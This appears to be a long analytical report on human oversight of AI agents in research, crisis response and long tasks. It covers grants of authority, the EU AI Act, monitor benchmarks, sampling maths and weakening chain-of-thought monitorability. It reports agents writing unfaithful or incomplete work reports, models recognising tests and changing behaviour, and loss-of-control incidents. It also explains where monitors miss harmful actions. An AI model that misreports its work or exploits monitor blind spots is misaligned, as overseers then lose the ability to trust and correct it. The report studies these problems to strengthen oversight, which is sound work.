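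The problem becomes harder to correct as people do less of the work. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Clark argued in June 2026 that AI systems could soon design and train their own successors. Each version of Claude could then come from the previous one "without human involvement". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that securing and monitoring models would matter much more in that case. The figures from Google DeepMind and Anthropic suggest that this had not happened by the autumn, but they don't show that the people involved would notice a faulty grader.

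### Whether checking can wait

A developer could argue that research needs less supervision than other agent work because someone will check the results later. Most experiments harm nobody when they fail, and science has always relied on people repeating and criticising each other's work. Watching every step would waste time on ideas that lead nowhere. This argument is largely right when an analysis runs in a sandbox and nobody uses the results until an expert has reviewed them.

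People can check agents' work afterward only if they have time. Wilmers and colleagues found that at Anthropic, human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. A laboratory could reach the same limit if agents suggest hypotheses faster than its scientists can test them.

A laboratory's backlog of untested hypotheses can grow faster even if AI speeds up testing as much as it speeds up producing hypotheses. If a laboratory produces ten hypotheses a month and tests eight, its backlog grows by two a month. If AI doubles both numbers, the backlog grows by four a month.

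A backlog of unchecked results is more dangerous than a backlog of hypotheses. Researchers know that a hypothesis still needs testing, but an agent's finished analysis, with a plot and a confident summary, looks as though it has already been checked. Researchers under pressure may start using it before anyone has examined the method.

Slow review also does harm. If an agent finds a promising treatment, a month's wait for review delays its development by a month. A laboratory could shorten the queue by having software rerun analyses on fresh data and having experts review only the choices of method. It could also ask agents for fewer results, since producing more than anyone can check adds little to what the laboratory knows.

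Human review of AI research can come after agents finish the work, but it has to come before the result shapes another model. A developer could let agents try hundreds of ideas in a sandbox with little supervision, then require a person who did not run the work to examine the data, the grader and the tests before any of the work goes into a major training run. That person would need the power to delay the run. Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, which would give reviewers some of the time they need.

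## Oversight of agents that handle crises

Agents could help in emergencies by mapping damage, sending out ambulances or cutting an infected computer off from a hospital's network. A scientist can usually wait a day for someone to check an agent's analysis, but a family stranded on a flooded roof needs help sooner. For each emergency use, someone therefore has to decide whether the agent may act before a person approves.

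An agent can also cause a crisis, for instance by escaping its developer's control. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that developers write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare containment measures that work quickly, because containment may fail once an AI system controls significant resources. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts is one such escalation procedure. Pausing the agent makes sense in these incidents, but it may do harm when the agent is helping to contain a crisis.

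### The argument from speed

Someone who wants agents to act alone in a crisis could argue:

1. In a crisis, harm grows by the minute.
2. People understand and decide more slowly than agents.
3. Waiting for a person therefore costs lives.
4. So agents should handle crises without human supervision.

The first premise is true of some decisions and not others, even within a single crisis:

| Crisis | Decisions that take seconds or minutes | Decisions that can take hours or longer |
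|---|---|---|
| Grid failure | Disconnecting a faulty line | Choosing which districts get power back first |
| Network attack | Isolating an infected computer | Judging when systems are safe to reconnect |
| Flood | Closing a tunnel as water enters | Evacuating a town |
| Epidemic | Very few | Closing schools, allocating vaccines |

Protective equipment disconnects a faulty power line in a fraction of a second, under conditions engineers chose in advance, and nobody expects an engineer to approve each disconnection. At the other extreme, a government loses very little by delaying school closures for an hour while officials check the figures.

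The second premise is mostly true, but waiting for a human decision does not always delay the response. If a helicopter crew needs 20 minutes to get ready, a two-minute check of the destination during that time does not delay takeoff. Software can also help people work faster. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review by Europe's science academies for the European Commission, describes how the relief organisation Rescue Global worked with AI agents during a disaster response in Nepal. When time was short, the agents drafted the first plan. They then watched for signs that its assumptions no longer held, while the responders compared scenarios and replanned.

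The third premise assumes that the agent is right. If it is wrong, waiting for approval may save lives. Even when waiting leads to deaths, the conclusion does not follow, because people can also supervise the agent by limiting it beforehand, watching it work and reversing what it did. The argument therefore supports removing approval for some urgent actions, but not removing supervision.

### When a wrong act is worse than a late one

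Suppose an agent's proposed action has a chance *q* of being wrong, in which case it would do harm *W*. A reviewer catches a share *c* of wrong actions but takes *d* minutes, and each minute of delay does harm *h* if the action was right. Review is worthwhile when

$$q\,c\,W>(1-q)\,h\,d$$

If an agent is wrong one time in ten and the reviewer catches half of its mistakes, waiting for approval is justified only if a wrong act does more than 18 times as much harm as the delay. If the agent is wrong one time in 100, the ratio rises to 198. Greater accuracy therefore weakens the case for requiring approval of routine actions, but a sufficiently harmful mistake can still justify the wait. Isolating the wrong office computer loses someone a morning's work, but sending the only rescue helicopter to the wrong valley could leave the people who needed it to die.

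Reviewers also do worse work in a crisis. During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals used AI to help read chest scans while staff shortages led them to bring in clinicians without enough experience. SAPEA lists fatigue and inexperience among the factors that could lead clinicians to accept the AI's suggestions uncritically. This lowers *c* in the inequality, so an approval step may add delay but very little safety.

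Sometimes the urgency comes from the system rather than the crisis. Some governments used apps to enforce home quarantine, and Ukraine's gave people only 15 minutes to send a selfie. Faults in facial recognition, wifi and location data caused such apps to falsely report people for breaking quarantine, and officials then had to check in person. The epidemic did not require an answer within 15 minutes, and a phone call before each report would have taken almost no effort.

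### What to leave to people

SAPEA found that AI does best at well-defined tasks with plenty of data, in frequent disasters such as floods, wildfires and droughts. It can monitor the environment continuously, support early warnings, assess damage from satellite images and sift social media faster than human analysts. A system can perform worse in regions or on types of hazard it wasn't trained on.

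The review advises against using AI for moral decisions that involve trade-offs, cases that depend on local knowledge, unprecedented crises, and work that depends on trust and human connection. For example, an agent could estimate how many people each of two evacuation plans would save, but it has no mandate to decide which town to evacuate first.

An assessment that looks factual can still depend on the method used. Researchers ranked communes in Burkina Faso by social vulnerability in two ways, using the same datasets. One method relied on theories of what makes people vulnerable, and the other derived the pattern from the data. Many of the communes that ranked most vulnerable under the first method ranked least vulnerable under the second. If an aid agency's agent had chosen one of these methods without telling anyone, the agency would have let the agent decide who got help first.

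The technical limits may have changed, since models have improved a great deal since December 2025. SAPEA itself cites progress in predicting rare tropical cyclones. But better forecasting does not give an agent the authority to choose between towns.

SAPEA reports "no evidence as yet on adequate control levels" for different uses of AI in crises, and it offers policy options instead of a standard. One is to require certification of AI tools before civil protection services use them, with independent audits and workflows that combine people and AI. SAPEA acknowledges that this could slow responses, require more staff and be difficult to carry out under pressure. It also found that developers and services do not consistently build in human approval or test it under stress, though exercises could correct this.

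Its most useful recommendation is that people set the rules for action before a crisis, including thresholds and the order of priorities, whatever tool later supplies the forecast. A city might decide in spring to evacuate the riverside if the chance of a severe flood passes 30%. An agent could then estimate the chance but could not quietly change the threshold.

### Earning autonomy in disaster mapping

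After a flood or earthquake, rescue teams use maps that analysts make from satellite images. Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Before Autonomy*, examined whether agents could take over this work. They reanalysed twelve published benchmarks for agents that work with satellite images or maps. Only one repeated its runs, three included questions unanswerable from the data, and none measured whether an agent's confidence matched its accuracy.

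The results they did contain were worrying. In one set of tests, an agent system completed 79.7% of its tasks but made the correct tool calls in only 25.4% of them. On a benchmark built from 45 disasters, the best agents trailed an expert's sequence of steps by 7 percentage points when a task needed two or three tool calls, and by 56 points when it needed eleven or more. On another benchmark, the model that solved the largest share of answerable tasks was the worst at recognising unanswerable ones, rejecting 17% of them. Letting agents reflect and try again produced more correct answers but also more wrong ones, so the share of answers that were correct barely changed.

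Angelidis and colleagues therefore want agents to earn autonomy one rung at a time. They adapt the five user roles of Feng and colleagues and attach a requirement to each:

| Analyst's role | What the agent does | What it has to show | Support from current evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Finds images and looks up facts | That it admits when no suitable image exists | Partial |
| Collaborator | Drafts a flood map for the analyst to edit | Accuracy, with a map of its uncertainty | Partial |
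| Consultant | Runs several steps, with checkpoints | Repeatable results on past disasters, and useful refusals | Short tasks only |
| Approver | Produces a finished map for approval | Agreement with analysts during live events, and evidence that they can re-run | None |
| Observer | Acts without approval | Continued reliability under constant monitoring | Minor tasks only, such as screening images for cloud |

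"Repeatable" has an exact meaning here. If an agent gets *m* of *n* runs of a task right, the estimated chance that *k* independent runs would all be right is

$$\binom{m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If an agent succeeds in four out of five test runs, the chance that a randomly chosen run succeeded is 80%, but the chance that two randomly chosen runs both succeeded is 60%, and for three runs it is 40%. An emergency service that will rely on the agent in repeated floods should care about the lower figures.

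An agent would advance in stages, first repeating benchmark tasks, including some with no answer because, for example, cloud covers the area. It would then replay past emergencies using only the images available at the time, and testers would compare its maps with those that analysts delivered. Next, it would work alongside analysts during live disasters without releasing anything. Its maps would enter the service's normal quality control only after it passed these stages. The service would set the pass marks and return the agent to an earlier stage if it failed.

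Angelidis and colleagues conclude that current agents merit only assistive roles, meaning the first two rungs. They base this as much on a lack of tests as on poor results, and many of the results come from older models such as GPT-4o. Newer agents may well do better, but nobody has published a replay or live shadow test of one. Replay also can't show how an agent would handle an unprecedented disaster, because it relies on records of past ones.

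They also answer the objection that a person will check the map anyway. She can check only what the agent shows her, so without its uncertainty and evidence she is approving the map without really checking it. They consider a confident wrong map worse than a declined request, because the map can lead to deaths while declining causes a delay of minutes.

### When EU law requires an overseer

Two entries in the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses concern crises. One covers systems that evaluate emergency calls, dispatch or set priorities for police, firefighters or ambulances, or triage emergency patients. The other covers safety components of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 14's duty of human oversight will apply to both from December 2027.

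The European Commission's *Essential Services* and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* give examples from draft guidelines, on which the Commission consulted until July 2026:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Ranking calls to the 112 emergency number by urgency | Transcribing calls and picking out keywords |
| Recommending where to send crews to fight a wildfire | Modelling how a wildfire might spread |
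| Adjusting traffic lights in response to traffic | Analysing traffic without changing anything |
| Sensing pressure in a drinking-water system | Monitoring an electricity network for cyberattacks |

A recommendation about crews is high-risk even though staff make the final decision, but a forecast is not, although a wrong one could also send crews to the wrong place. Most disaster-mapping agents would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk list, unless they also recommended where rescuers should go.

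In the draft's electricity examples, software that detects anomalies in the grid is high-risk if it supports decisions about load, stability or shutdown, but not if it detects them for an operator to check. It is unclear how a provider would tell the two uses apart, and the distinction is hard to reconcile with the draft's own principle that adding a human does not change a system's status.

An agent that defends a hospital's network would probably fall outside both entries, because it does not handle emergency calls or patients, and hospitals are not among the listed types of infrastructure. Recital 55 of the Act also excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from the safety components of critical infrastructure. That exclusion makes sense for software that only raises an alarm, such as the Commission's example of a monitor that alerts security staff and operates separately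 from the systems that control the grid. It is much harder to justify for an agent that can disconnect equipment, since a mistake could cause the physical harm that the Act is meant to prevent.

SAPEA reads Article 14 as prohibiting high-risk systems that run without routine human oversight, even in disasters where time is critical. On that reading, an agent could still dispatch ambulances without asking for approval, provided that a supervisor watched. SAPEA also warns of a gap left by the Act's exemption for systems used for national security. A government that treated a terrorist attack or chemical incident as a security matter could use an agent that the Act does not cover.

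### The military comparison

Weapons are the most extreme case of the argument that human oversight is too slow, because a slower army may lose and a mistaken strike cannot be undone. The draft text in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons would require "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Governments increasingly accept that people can exercise some of this judgment before a weapon is deployed.

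*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) argues that agents built on language models cannot meet this requirement when they combine battlefield data or manage a battle in which people may be killed. Suppose a commander says that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and asks an agent to find it. The agent decides which cameras to use, how to reconcile conflicting reports, and when it has enough evidence to report back to a person. It may also change its plan because of something it remembers from an earlier mission. These choices largely determine which truck the soldiers attack. Davidovic argues that human judgement matters only if it is a key part of the explanation for the outcome, and that it is not in this case.

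Davidovic argues that the judgement people exercised when they designed and tested the agent is too remote from the outcome if the agent has since reinterpreted its goal and circumstances. People also could not monitor the agent themselves as it works, because there is far too much data. A second AI system would have to do the monitoring, and it would need to interpret the data itself.

The argument is persuasive when an agent presents a single conclusion that nobody can check in time, but less so when an officer can look at the camera images herself. Even an officer who sees only the conclusion can prevent a death by refusing to fire. Davidovic also concedes that it is unclear how far armies have progressed with such agents.

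Civilian agencies face a milder form of the same problem. An agent that merges hundreds of flood reports into one map decides what the emergency manager will see, no matter who signs the evacuation order. Instructions given beforehand can also leave decisions to the agent. If a hospital tells an agent to "protect patient care", the agent has to decide what that means during a cyberattack. The hospital makes the decision itself if it tells the agent to disconnect any office computer on which a particular warning sign appears.

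### Authority granted in advance

Authority granted in advance is permission for an agent to take specified actions in a specified emergency without asking at the time. People still make the decision, but they make it when they are rested and can consult others. A usable grant would state:

- the trigger, and the exact response it permits;
- the limits on scope, such as which machines the agent may touch and how many;
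- how long the authority lasts, and what happens when it expires;
- the people the agent must call, in order, and what it does if nobody answers;
- who reviews its actions afterwards, and by when.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, supports several of these terms. The agencies address operators of critical infrastructure, among others. They want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. An agent should not change its own privileges or be able to alter its logs. It should pass authority to another agent only with approval, or with an expiry timer and a record of who granted what. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes.

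Other parts of the guidance fit crises less well. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most emergency work. They also want people to approve high-impact actions, such as system resets, beforehand, and want agents to stop and call a person when uncertain. These are good defaults in ordinary conditions, but stopping during a fast attack can also cause harm. A narrow grant of authority can partly reconcile the guidance with the need for speed, because a person has approved the action beforehand and the grant's limits keep the impact low.

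If an agent has blocked an attacker and the block ends when the agent's authority expires, the attacker can get back in. It is usually safer to bar the agent from taking new actions after its authority expires but keep its existing measures in place until a person decides whether to lift them. If a measure itself endangers patients, a hospital might instead let it end when the agent's authority does.

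Fixed responses have weaknesses too. An attacker who learns the trigger could fake an infection to make a hospital disconnect its own computers, which is another reason to limit how many the agent may isolate. Fixed responses may also be useless in a crisis that nobody foresaw, in which case the agent should fall back on calling people. The agent itself may also be unavailable. *Keeping humans in the loop* (Kates and Martuscello) points out that many of the most capable AI systems depend on a connection to a cloud service, so emergency managers must still be able to do the work by hand.

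The deployer can define the agent's limits, but the product builder has to enforce them in software that the agent cannot change. The frontier developer is best placed to test whether its model tries to get around those limits, and to warn customers if it does.

### A hospital network under attack

Suppose three hospitals share a computer network. Their managers, doctors and security staff have agreed that if an agent detects malicious software encrypting files, it may isolate up to 20 office computers and block traffic from the office network to other systems. This authority lasts an hour. The agent may not disconnect medical equipment or any system that doctors use to treat patients.

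At 02:10 the agent detects the warning sign on four computers in the accounts department. Suppose that the number of infected computers would double every five minutes. If the agent had to wait half an hour for an engineer to wake up, log in and approve its response, the number would reach

$$4\times 2^{30/5}=256$$

| Time | What happens | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | The agent isolates the four computers and telephones the engineer on call | The agent, under the grant |
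| 02:15 | The engineer has not answered, so the agent calls her deputy, who does | The agent, under the grant |
| 02:18 | The warning sign appears on the server that holds blood-test results; the agent blocks office traffic to it and asks for a decision | The agent for the block, people for anything further |
| 02:26 | The laboratory starts telephoning urgent results to the wards, and the deputy disconnects the server | The deputy and the senior doctor on duty |
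| 03:10 | The agent's authority expires; the four computers stay isolated | The deputy, who renews it for an hour |

Someone on the call list must be reached before the agent hits its limit of 20 computers. If isolation failed and the infection kept doubling, it would pass 20 computers in about 12 minutes. If reaching someone took 15 minutes, the agent would run out of authority before anyone was in charge. The calls must also go through a telephone system that does not depend on the network under attack.

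If the warning had been false, and the agent had mistaken new backup software for an attack, isolating four office computers overnight would have barely disrupted the hospitals. Disconnecting the server, however, could have killed a patient in intensive care by delaying a blood result, so the hospitals were right to reserve that decision for people. They also need to decide in advance what happens to the server if no one answers, because that choice involves weighing one group of patients against another.

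Within a week, someone who was not on duty that night should compare the agent's log with the telephone records and the infected machines. She should check whether the trigger was accurate, whether the deputy had enough information at 02:18, and whether the disconnection harmed anyone. The hospitals could suspend the grant until she finishes, but another attack might come first. Keeping the grant in force with a lower limit, say five computers, would be safer, and the hospitals should restore the full 20 only if her findings support it.

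## Why oversight of long tasks is hard to specify

The three hospitals could authorise their agent in advance because they knew what an attack would look like and which computers they could spare. Most long tasks are less predictable. Suppose a retailer gives an agent five years of order records and asks why customers return goods. The agent works for ten hours overnight and takes 2,000 actions, such as opening files, running short programs and correcting its own mistakes. Under a rule that only requires someone to oversee this work, the analyst in charge would have to guess when to look and what to look for.

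The argument that such a rule is hard to improve goes roughly like this:

1. A long task has no natural decision points at which a person could judge it.
2. Each step can look harmless while the steps together do harm.
3. Reviewing every step defeats the purpose of delegating the task.
4. The summary that the agent writes may omit what matters.
5. So a rule that requires full review is impractical, and a rule that accepts anything less may miss the harm.

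Each premise is only partly true, and a more exact rule would have to make use of the exceptions.

### Finding a decision point

Baum and colleagues point out that the usual models of oversight come from systems with identifiable moments for a person to step in. A CV-screening program produces a ranking, and a recruiter accepts or rejects it. The retailer's agent instead makes many small choices in sequence, and nothing marks the one where the analysis went wrong.

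Harm still becomes irreversible at some particular moment, and people can often identify beforehand the last step at which intervening would prevent it. In a database migration, that step comes just before the deletion, and in the retailer's case, just before the company acts on the report. A rule could easily require a checkpoint there. *StepSafe* (2026), which describes a way to train monitors for agents, distinguishes this last step from the one where the risk first becomes visible. Nobody can say in advance when the risk will become visible, and an analyst who waits for the last step has to judge ten hours of work at once.

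*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) proposes putting checkpoints where uncertainty is high and where an action affects someone other than the user. Anyone drafting a rule will find few published examples to copy. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, mostly research papers. Forty clearly showed how the agent's use of tools was controlled, but only six clearly showed where the checkpoints were. Companies may have checkpoints that they don't describe in public.

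### Harmless steps, harmful sum

Suppose the retailer's agent removes orders with no first name, because the records look incomplete. Later it removes orders for more than 100 items as probable typing errors, and then orders that nobody paid for at checkout, because they look abandoned. An experienced analyst might do any of these. But some business customers order under a company name, some buy in bulk and some pay by invoice. Each filter removes some of them, and the three together remove nearly all. The agent then explains why households return goods and presents this as the answer for all customers.

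Baum and colleagues give a similar example, in which the agent handling a research leader's email has a good reason for every meeting it declines. Over a week, however, most of the declined requests come from students, who tend to ask at short notice. The leader considers supervising students central to her job and would reject this pattern, but she could not see it from any single refusal.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, warns that because early errors carry forward, an agent that looks safe on average can still produce rare, catastrophic chains of actions. It recommends that testers count violations both per step and per run.

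A check on single actions can catch serious harms that happen in one step, such as a deletion. An overseer can also detect accumulated harm once she knows what to count, but working that out is the hard part. A weekly tally of refusals by type of correspondent would reveal the neglect of students, and a tally of orders by type of customer, before and after cleaning, would quickly reveal the retailer's problem. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) suggests a more general method, in which a monitor compares the whole run with the task the user delegated and looks for signs that the agent has expanded its role or rewritten its goal.

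### The price of full review

Long, unattended work rules out reviewing every action before it executes, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents. If the retailer's analyst spent 30 seconds on each of the 2,000 actions, she would need 16.7 hours. If the agent had to wait for each review, its ten-hour job would take nearly 27 hours.

If the analyst would have needed 40 hours to do the job herself, 16.7 hours of checking still saves her more than half the time. Full review defeats the purpose of delegating only when checking takes about as long as doing the work, or when the delay itself does harm. A rule could reasonably require it for a short run with a lot at stake. The stronger objection is that full review probably wouldn't work, given how quickly the testers in Anthropic's trial stopped noticing dangerous commands.

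Shi and DiFranzo argue that when human review is left out, the work of checking moves to whoever sets the agent's permissions, tests the result and repairs the damage. They call this the "reduced-supervision paradox". A company that counts only the hours its analyst no longer spends reviewing will overestimate how much time the agent saves.

### What the summary leaves out

Most users read the agent's own account of its work instead of the full log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and someone who read only the report could reconstruct roughly 20% of the log. Reports left out about as much in sessions that went well as in those that a person later had to correct, so readers could not use missing detail to identify sessions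 that needed correction. Readers most need an accurate account when an agent has departed from its plan, but the further an agent had departed, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what it had done.

A good summary of 2,000 actions should leave out most of them. An omission matters only if the missing facts would have changed the reader's next decision. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) tests for this by comparing the instructions that follow from a report alone with those that follow once the missing facts are restored.

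An agent's reports on its work can also be false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted that it was inaccurate or unsupported. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed a database by making sure certain tables existed before other programs looked for them. But its new routine discarded every database command it was given, and the same errors appeared when the user restarted the server. Cases found this way exclude false claims that no user challenged, which are more dangerous.

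The retailer's analyst could ignore the summary and read the whole log, but that would take the full 16.7 hours. She could instead read only part of it.

### Sampling 2,000 actions

Suppose three of the agent's 2,000 actions are harmful. The analyst picks actions at random, spends 30 seconds on each, recognises a harmful one whenever she sees it, and does so in time to act. If she reads a share *f* of the log and *k* actions are harmful, her chance of seeing at least one of them is very nearly

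$$P=1-(1-f)^k$$

Reading 5% of the log, or 100 actions, takes her 50 minutes and gives her a chance of about 14%. To reach 95% she needs

$$f=1-0.05^{1/3}\approx 0.63$$

which is about 1,260 actions and 10.5 hours of reading, longer than the agent spent on the job.

Sampling works much better when faults are common. With 30 harmful actions instead of three, the same 50 minutes would give the reviewer a 79% chance of seeing one. A rule requiring reviewers to sample 5% of every run would therefore help catch agents that make frequent mistakes, but it would usually miss a rare disastrous action.

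The assumption that she recognises harm on sight is optimistic. If she recognised only half of the harmful actions she saw, she would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching none after reading the entire log. The retailer's three filters are even harder to catch, because she might have to see all of them to notice the problem. Her chance of seeing all three is *f*³, which is one in 8,000 for a 5% sample. To raise that chance to 95%, she would need to read 98% of the log.

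Ranking the actions by risk changes the result a great deal. Suppose a program sorts the log so well that each harmful action has a 60% chance of landing in the riskiest 5%. The analyst reads those 100 actions in the same 50 minutes, and her chance of seeing at least one harmful action rises from 14% to

$$1-0.4^3\approx 94\%$$

That is almost as good as reading at random for 10.5 hours, but it depends on a program that can identify which of 2,000 ordinary-looking actions deserve her attention.

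### AgentMonBench

AgentMonBench, a benchmark from October 2026, tests whether AI monitors can find consequential choices that an agent never showed its user. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built it from software projects and real coding sessions, with 100 examples in each of three parts:

- *SpecGAP* removes several requirements from a project's instructions but leaves the code alone. The monitor has to notice what the code does that the instructions no longer specify, such as how a test scores unanswered questions.
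- *SilentSwap* makes five changes to a project's code that contradict its instructions but still pass its existing tests. One might replace a check for exact answers with a check for similar ones.
- *FeedbackTrace* uses sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had decided, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor sees only what came before the objection and has to identify the decision.

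Sun and colleagues tested eight models on the raw material, and then again with a method of their own that organises it. The method groups pieces of evidence that belong to the same activity, links related activities, and keeps a reference to the original line or message. These are the best scores that any model achieved, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Part | What the score measures | Raw material | Organised evidence |
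|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Identifying the missing requirements | 0.494 | 0.558 |
| SilentSwap | Locating the changed code | 0.510 | 0.605 |
| FeedbackTrace | Identifying the decision the user objected to | 0.513 | 0.518 |

Monitors did worse on longer sessions. Three models working from the raw record cited at least one correct piece of evidence 67% of the time on average in the shortest third of the FeedbackTrace sessions, and 42% of the time in the longest third. Organising the evidence recovered about 11 percentage points of that drop.

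Most of the failures would have occurred even with better access to the record. Sun and colleagues examined the errors that three of the monitors made on FeedbackTrace when given organised evidence. In every case, the monitor had the relevant events but failed to identify their significance. A law that only required complete logs would not solve this problem.

The benchmark covers only software, and newer models may score higher than the eight it tested. Two other models did much of the scoring, and the scores they gave for locating the changed code differed by about 0.1 on average. No human overseer took part, so the scores do not show whether a person would make better decisions with a monitor's help. FeedbackTrace also relies on users' objections, so the real sessions can't include choices that users never noticed.

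A separate test measured false alarms, using 50 examples per part that contained a decision worth disclosing and 50 that did not. On the real sessions, GLM-5.3 with organised evidence flagged 54% of the first group and 16% of the second. Suppose monitors flagged single actions in the retailer's log at the rates they achieved in this test:

| Monitor | Harmful and harmless examples flagged | Actions to read | Time | Chance of seeing a harmful action | Chance from a random sample of that size |
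|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 54% and 16% | 321 | 2.7 hours | 90% | 41% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% and 30% | 601 | 5 hours | 93% | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% and 84% | 1,680 | 14 hours | Over 99% | Over 99% |

GLM-5.3 would save the analyst most of a day, while GPT-5.6 Luna would flag so many actions that she might as well pick actions to review at random. The calculation is rough because it applies results for whole sessions to single actions and assumes that a monitor's mistakes are independent. A monitor that misses one of the retailer's filters because it lacks information about business customers will probably miss the other two, which could reduce GLM-5.3's 90% to as little as 54%. Even with GLM-5.3, only about one flag in 200 would be a harmful action, so the analyst would have to stay alert through many false alarms.

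### Who checks the checker?

AI-assisted oversight of agents is already common. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that people can't check runs of hundreds of steps, or the number of runs agents now produce, but that a small model trained as a verifier can find the harmful step for them. The verifier also makes mistakes, though, and if a second model checks it, something has to check that model, and so on.

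Sometimes the agent checks its own work. Sun and colleagues connected their self-review method to OpenAI's Codex and gave it five research tasks, running each once with the review and once without. In one task, Codex had to choose between versions of a program that sorts data into categories. The baseline got 86 of 120 validation cases right, and a version trained on 80 extra samples got 90. Codex recommended the second version when it ran without the review. When it used the review, it traced the extra samples, found that eight were altered copies of the validation cases, told the user, and kept the baseline. With the review, Codex disclosed the central problem in all five tasks. These results show that self-review can work, but one reviewed run per task is too few to show how often it does.

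Shi and DiFranzo are wary of systems that validate their own actions, and they found a clearly independent validator in only four of the 63 documents they examined. Independence affects how much a second monitor helps. Two monitors that each miss 46% of harmful actions for unrelated reasons will together miss only 21%. If they share the same blind spots, they will still miss 46%, and the second monitor will increase confidence without catching any more harmful actions.

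The regress can end with evidence that doesn't depend on any model's opinion. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls an agent's success verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own narrative can confirm it. The retailer could use the database's count of orders before and after cleaning. A person can also measure a monitor's reliability without rereading everything it read, by planting harmful actions and counting how many it misses. If it catches 54 of 100, its true detection rate for harmful actions of that kind is probably between 44% and 64%. The company then knows roughly how much harm to expect, although the planted actions will resemble only those that its testers thought of.

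*Beyond Suspicious Steps* warns that an overcautious monitor could interrupt legitimate expert work, or encourage people to rely on its alarms and stop checking for problems themselves.

### Monitoring is getting harder

Many monitors read both an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* described reading the chain of thought as a promising but imperfect way to detect an intention to misbehave, and warned that this method might not last. OpenAI now depends on it for many of its internal agents.

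In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report based partly on interviews with 25 experts. The report said that existing methods largely worked well for the systems of the time but relied on features of those systems that were likely to erode, and that newer methods were not ready to replace them. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions alone would be enough to prevent harm. The report also noted that frontier models were increasingly able to recognise tests and change their behaviour, which is a problem for anyone who relies on planted faults.

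*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. UK AISI tracked the properties that monitoring depends on when it tested models before release. By December, many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

A rule that names one method, such as reading the chain of thought, could become obsolete while companies still complied with it. A safer rule would let companies use any method but require them to meet a stated detection rate, measured again for each new model.

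### Boundaries set before the run

If people can't follow a run closely, they can make more of the decisions before it starts. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. They begin with Sheridan's description of a supervisor's job, which is to plan the task, teach it to the machine, monitor the work, intervene when necessary and learn for next time. Because automation makes monitoring the hardest part, they put more weight on planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

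The person in charge writes down what Baum and colleagues call a "normative agenda", which has four kinds of content. The retailer's might look like this:

| Content | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first if goals conflict | Explain returns, and put accuracy before speed |
| Authorisation boundaries | Which actions, tools and data are allowed | Work on a copy of the orders, and contact no customers |
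| Considerations | Values and commitments for cases that the rules don't settle | Business customers matter as much as households |
| Escalation triggers | When to stop and ask a person | Filters have together removed more than 2% of orders |

The agent works within the agenda, which the analyst later compares with the run and revises. This review can uncover commitments that people never thought to write down. The research leader might discover how much she cares about student meetings only when she sees that the agent has declined them for a week.

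A written agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues rely on training, limits built into the agent, and outside controls such as sandboxes. They also want the agenda to preserve the reasons behind its rules, the records to be readable enough to compare with the agenda, and revisions to take effect promptly. They conclude that a high-risk agent should not be deployed until someone can build it to meet these conditions. They acknowledge that an organisation could also go through the whole process for show, with tidy agendas and regular inspections that change nothing.

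Baum and colleagues do not think anyone can set boundaries that cover every consideration relevant to a novel task in advance, because a fact that favours an action in one case can count against it in another. They rely on revising the agenda. Revision suits an agent that answers dozens of emails an hour, since the company can use the first week's mistakes to improve the second week's agenda. It suits a database migration much less well, because the company may do the migration only once and the damage could come before the first revision. Testing the agenda in a sandbox, as Baum and colleagues suggest, would reveal some of the gaps.

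An agenda can also tell the agent to stop when a situation is unfamiliar, but something must then recognise that it is unfamiliar. A language model may struggle to do this from a log of 2,000 actions, most of which are irrelevant. Baum and colleagues cite research by Kilov and colleagues in which language models handled neatly packaged ethical cases well but struggled to pick out the morally relevant details from noisy material.

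Boundaries on an agent's effects work better when something unexpected happens. Suppose business customers placed 4% of the retailer's orders, and nobody foresaw that three sensible filters would remove them. The 2% trigger would stop the agent by the time half of those orders were gone. It would also stop the agent for removing harmless duplicates, which would take a few minutes of the analyst's time. Blocking a network connection similarly works against attempts that nobody imagined.

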